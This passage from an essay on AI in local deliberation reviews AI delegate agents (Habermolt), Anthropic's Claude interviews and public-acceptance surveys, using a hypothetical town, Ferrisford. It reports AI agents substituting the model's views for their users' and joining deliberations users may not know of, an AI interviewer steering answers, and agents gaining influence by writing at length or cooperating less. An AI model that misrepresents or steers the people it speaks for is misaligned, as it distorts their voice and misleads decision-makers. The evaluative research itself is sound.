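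An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text called its memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements that agents have proposed as common ground, and can propose one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the agents' rankings. If a new statement appears later, the software puts it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the agents can update their rankings. Users can edit everything their agent has done, but Low and colleagues note that users may be unaware of most of the deliberations it joins.

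Suppose a Ferrisford resident tells her agent in spring that she loves the riverside and misses having a garden. In autumn, the agent joins a deliberation on the mill site and argues for a park instead of homes. By then her son is looking for a flat, so she would choose homes. The council counts her as a supporter of the park, even though she never said anything about the mill site.

The researchers looked for signs that agents were substituting the model's views for their users'. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after the agent interviewed the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran on other software were just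 as similar, and agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. But the result fits Dong and Yakura's finding that models vary less than the people they imitate, even when given those people's backgrounds. If a town uses delegates at all, it should have them ask users about the riverside before speaking about it, although this takes up some of the time that delegates are supposed to save.

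Users could correct such mistakes, but few did. Each week the site emailed them about the action most likely to have misrepresented them, with a link for correcting it. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, though some of the others may have been satisfied. A correction usually updated the agent's memory, but similar opinions that the agent had already submitted elsewhere stayed the same. Users had to find and fix those by hand, which took more work if their agent had been more active.

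Low and colleagues also tested ten ways of producing a joint statement, using opinions from ten of the deliberations. They conclude that statements which represent everyone tend to be vague, while specific ones lose support. Their figures are less clear. Two AI judges compared each statement with one produced by a simple request to a model. According to GPT-5.4 mini, a version written to be specific represented only 26% of the agents better than the simple one did, against 62% for Habermolt's own winning statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 put these figures at 87% and 93%. Both judges rated the specific version much more useful to a policymaker, so by Claude's ratings a town could have specific wording with almost no loss of representation. The users themselves didn't judge any of these statements, although asking them would have been the obvious way to settle the question.

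### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

A model can also interview people about their hopes without speaking for them afterwards. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers.

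The main question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude put each person's answer into a single category. The largest was "professional excellence", with 18.8%, followed by personal transformation and help with managing daily life. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve social problems such as disease or poverty.

Many people started by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about having more time for their families. A paper form would have missed this. The follow-up question may also have led people to think that work was not a good enough answer, much as the model in Ferrisford steered the father towards houses and jobs.

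The interviews left out people who don't use Claude, and they may want different things. At about the same time, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and weighted the answers to match the population. In the results, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Some of the contrast with the interviews comes from the questions, because the survey offered a list of 17 hopes, while the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you". Ferrisford would get equally different answers if it asked residents what they wanted from the town instead of what the town should be like.

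The YouGov survey gives better evidence that AI users differ from other people. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A town that interviews people only through a chatbot could therefore overestimate how optimistic its residents are about technology. YouGov's panel is online, so the survey also misses people who don't use the internet.

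Both studies were also about AI. Someone who hopes for a future with very little AI could mention this as a fear, but it would hardly fit any of the nine categories of hope.

### Who could correct the AI

The cases differ most in how easily people could correct what the AI wrote about them.

| Case | Who took part | What the AI wrote | Who could correct it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
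| Tokyo | Anyone who sent in an opinion | Summaries of grouped opinions; a page of predictions | Officials; the public could comment on the draft strategy | New policy fields in an official strategy |
| We the People | 2,409 people from 435 districts | Follow-up questions; a synthesis of answers | The organisers; participants voted on the statements | A declaration without official force |
| Esch | 40 residents chosen by lot | Transcripts, translations and summaries; help with drafting | Members at their own table, then facilitators | Recommendations that the city promised to examine |
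| Habermolt | Users of 159 agents | Opinions, rankings and joint statements | Each user, at any time | Winning statements on the website |
| Claude interviews | 80,508 Claude users | Questions; categories of hopes | Anthropic's researchers | A published study |

Habermolt gave its users the most power to make corrections, but hardly any of them used it. In Esch, members checked the summary as part of the meeting. The conversation was fresh in their minds, so they could tell whether the summary was right, and they didn't have to remember to log in a week later. A town should have people check the summary while they are still taking part. An AI interviewer could read its summary back before the call ends, so that the father in Ferrisford could reply that he had been thinking of the school.

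That would protect what each person said, but someone still has to check how the answers are combined. Nobody in Tokyo could read 27,915 opinions to find out whether they had been grouped fairly. But the government could have sent each contributor a link to the group containing their opinion, with its summary and the policy beside it. People who had complained about crowds of tourists would then have seen their complaint next to a plan for more night-time tourism, with a month left to object.

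## Surveys on whether people accept AI in deliberation

The residents of Esch who corrected AI summaries had all agreed to take part. People who dislike the idea of AI in local politics may decline the invitation, and surveys of participants would then miss them. Some researchers have therefore surveyed the general public.

### An AI penalty in Germany

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,850 German adults that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. The participants came from an online panel and matched the population by age, gender, region and education. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and analysis plan on record before collecting any answers.

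Each person read short descriptions of six online discussion tasks, drawn at random from a list of twelve. AI tools did three of the six and humans did the other three, but the wording was otherwise almost the same. For example, one description said that AI tools (or human moderators, in the other version) could summarise contributions to give participants an overview. After each description, people rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in taking part. They also answered five questions about the quality they expected, such as whether they trusted the process and whether it would leave room for different views.

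| Ratings above the midpoint of the scale | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Both average scores fell by about 0.3 points, a drop Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call an "AI penalty". The fall in interest is modest, but it equals about one in six of those interested when humans did the work.

People were especially hesitant about AI that handles information and arguments, for example by summarising contributions, mapping arguments or combining opinions. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. Their hesitancy surprised the researchers, because experts usually see summarising and mapping arguments as the most promising uses. It may be justified, since AI summaries tend to leave out unusual views. Tokyo and Bowling Green used AI mainly for handling information and arguments.

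The penalty depended on people's views of AI, but not on their views of technology in general. Each extra point on a scale of worry about AI's risks to society added about 0.13 points to the fall in interest. Someone two points more worried than average would lose about 0.56 points of interest, and someone a little over two points less worried would lose none. The penalty was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, and among those who thought it could develop a personality or a sense of morals. People who often used AI were slightly more willing to take part, but they didn't expect better quality.

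The researchers also asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest to explain why. A language model sorted their answers. Distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45% of the reasons, and a preference for dealing with humans for 13%.

The design may overstate the penalty, because everyone saw both AI and human versions and could easily notice what had changed. Stated interest is also a poor guide to attendance. Income, education and having young children made no significant difference to stated interest, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that lack of time or money may matter only when people have to attend.

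### A new divide

Political discussions already attract people who are interested in politics and enjoy thinking hard. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that AI could add a "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't. This divide would cut across education and income, so a council could fill its usual quotas and still include too few people who are uncomfortable with AI.

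Participation can grow and become less balanced at the same time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Ferrisford has 12,000 adults, of whom 4,000 distrust AI. The council can hold a workshop with human facilitators or have an AI system interview people by phone. One in ten of those who distrust AI would agree to the interview, compared with three in ten of the others.

| | Workshop | AI interviews |
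|---|---|---|
| People who distrust AI | 20 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 2,400 |
| Total | 60 | 2,800 |
| Share who distrust AI | 33% | 14% |

Now suppose that 70% of those who distrust AI and 40% of the others want a park on the riverside, and that everyone else wants homes. The town is then evenly split. The workshop would show this if the people who came were typical of their group, but only 44% of those interviewed would want the park. The council would see a false majority for homes, and the large number of interviews would make the result look reliable.

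The interviews still reach twenty times as many people who distrust AI as the workshop does, and real workshops are seldom as balanced as this one. The council could also correct the count if it knew from a postal survey that a third of adults distrust AI. Giving each answer from that group three times the weight would restore an even split. This works only if those who answered think like those who refused, and it can't recover an idea that nobody sent in. Offering a human interviewer or a paper form to anyone who wants one would be better.

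The divide could matter more for a vision than for many policy questions, because people who distrust AI may also want a future with less technology, while the models' suggestions may already favor more of it.

### Surveys in other countries

The same researchers found a similar penalty in the United States and Britain, though for political campaigning. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in each country read about a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade them, using a human or a chatbot. They rated the chatbot a little over half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. But using a chatbot made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part.

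That could be because few people want to talk to a campaign they disagree with, whether a person or an AI does the talking. Each person also saw only one version, so the contrast between human and AI was less obvious than in the German study. In Britain, when asked if they would take part, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the chatbot than others did. So an AI interviewer might attract some residents who would never speak at a meeting, even as it puts off others. The American results didn't clearly show the same pattern.

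People's answers also depend on what they imagine the AI doing. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in community decisions. About half (49.7%) most wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted a human to do so. An AI could represent the arguments of 26.6%, but only 9.5% would be comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place. Similarly, 38% would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new rules on what it found.

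Judging by these answers, Ferrisford's residents would probably accept AI help with understanding a plan more readily than an AI delegate. But the sample was urban and recruited online, and two thirds were under 35, so it can't show what a whole town thinks. Some questions also lacked a non-AI comparison. For example, 77% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household, but many may have wanted the report and not cared who wrote it.

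*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them. It also covers a 2022 survey in Australia and Hong Kong, in which people who associated AI with analysis and prediction were more supportive of its use in areas such as urban planning than those who thought of humanoid robots.

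*Bridging Cities and Citizens with Generative AI* (2025) is the survey closest to the subject of visions. It asked 232 Saudi residents about AI in urban planning, and 86% were willing to take part through AI platforms. Visual tools were the most popular, preferred by 96 people, compared with 16 for chatbots. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the survey didn't compare AI platforms with human-run alternatives. Its result doesn't contradict the German finding, since people can be willing to use an AI platform and still prefer a human-run one.

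None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a long-term vision that AI had helped to write. People might object less to AI helping with a vision than with a law, because a vision rarely binds anyone directly. In CIP's survey, 65.8% of respondents thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. But people might object more to AI's help with a vision, because a vision is supposed to express who they are and what they hope for. Researchers could find out by showing people versions of a process for writing a town's vision that differ only in the task AI does.

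### People who have tried it

People who have taken part in a process with AI often rate it well. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts video discussions without a human moderator. Its software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to speak and moves the group through the agenda. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that participants were about as satisfied as people in similar face-to-face discussions. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions changed by similar amounts whether people met in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without one.

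The Finnish trial is good evidence that people who take part can manage without a human moderator, although the three researchers helped to develop the platform, and managing a queue is very different from drafting a vision. The trial doesn't show how many people would have refused to take part if the invitation had mentioned one of these formats.

A newer experiment by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In the second, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

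Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI. Satisfaction with the agents was 68% of the way from the single AI's score to direct discussion's, and fairness was 82% of the way. This response is more favorable than CIP's 9.5% would suggest, although the questions were different and nobody in the experiment could choose a discussion with other humans.

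One reason participants may be more positive than people who only read a description is self-selection. If only the 40% of Germans who were interested in AI-run sessions attended one, and 90% of them liked it, the organisers could truthfully report 90% approval, but those satisfied people would make up only 36% of the public. The 83% approval figure from Bowling Green has this weakness, and so do the ratings of AI-drafted statements by people who signed up for experiments.

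Using AI in a deliberation may also change people's minds about it. For example, someone who imagines a robot chairing the meeting may be relieved to find software that manages a queue. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that trying AI might make people more supportive, but point out that most people have to decide whether to attend before they have tried it.

How a survey describes the AI can also change people's answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested this with AI in decisions on tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Descriptions that mentioned risks, such as becoming dependent on the system or being unable to challenge it, lowered both trust and the sense of control. The German descriptions were favourable, promising for example to combine opinions "effectively and transparently",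 so more critical ones might have produced a larger penalty.

Finally, participants may be judging a text without thinking about who wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research in which readers preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source. It also describes 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. But if a council hid its use of AI and residents found out later, the concealment would be a better reason for distrust than the AI itself. Disclosure also doesn't always make a tool less useful. In two chatroom experiments reported in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot widened the range of arguments whether or not people knew it was AI.

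The best test would be a real invitation, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest. A city could randomly offer some residents a session with AI summaries and others a session with human note-takers, then compare how many signed up and what they thought of AI. If AI reduced sign-ups by a sixth, as it reduced interest in Germany, a trial with 10,000 invitations, the number Esch mailed, would detect the difference only about half the time, so several towns would have to run it together.

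### Acceptance and legitimacy

A town needs to know whether people accept AI in deliberation, because a vision that most residents refuse to take seriously won't guide anything. But people can be satisfied with a process that gives them no good reason to accept its result, so acceptance doesn't establish legitimacy.

Work by Anthis and colleagues shows how this can happen. Before their experiment with people, they ran 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they were told to write at length or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model. A resident whose agent wrote short, polite messages could lose influence without noticing, and still rate the process as fair. In the experiment with people, the agents all used one model and were told to be brief and honest. This may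 have reduced these differences, but participants' ratings couldn't show whether it did.

People may be less satisfied with a better-designed tool. Hausladen and colleagues argue that designers should want people to rely on AI appropriately, which may mean trusting it less. They cite research in which making people think for themselves reduced their overreliance on a confident-sounding system, though people liked it less. If Ferrisford chose its tool by satisfaction scores, it might reject one that made residents check each summary.

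People's judgements of a process also depend on whether they win. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), one participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Others wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and didn't consider "the majority supported it" a sufficient reason. A council should therefore separately report the ratings of people who disagree with the final vision. If the vision puts homes before the park and the park's supporters still think the process was fair, their approval is better evidence of fairness than approval from people who got what they wanted.

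Disapproval doesn't prove that a process is illegitimate either. Some people may refuse an AI interview because of a film they have seen, and a council doesn't have to give up a useful translation tool for that reason. But their absence still affects the legitimacy of a process that is supposed to represent the town, because it leaves out views that may be well founded, such as their reasons for wanting the ferry back.
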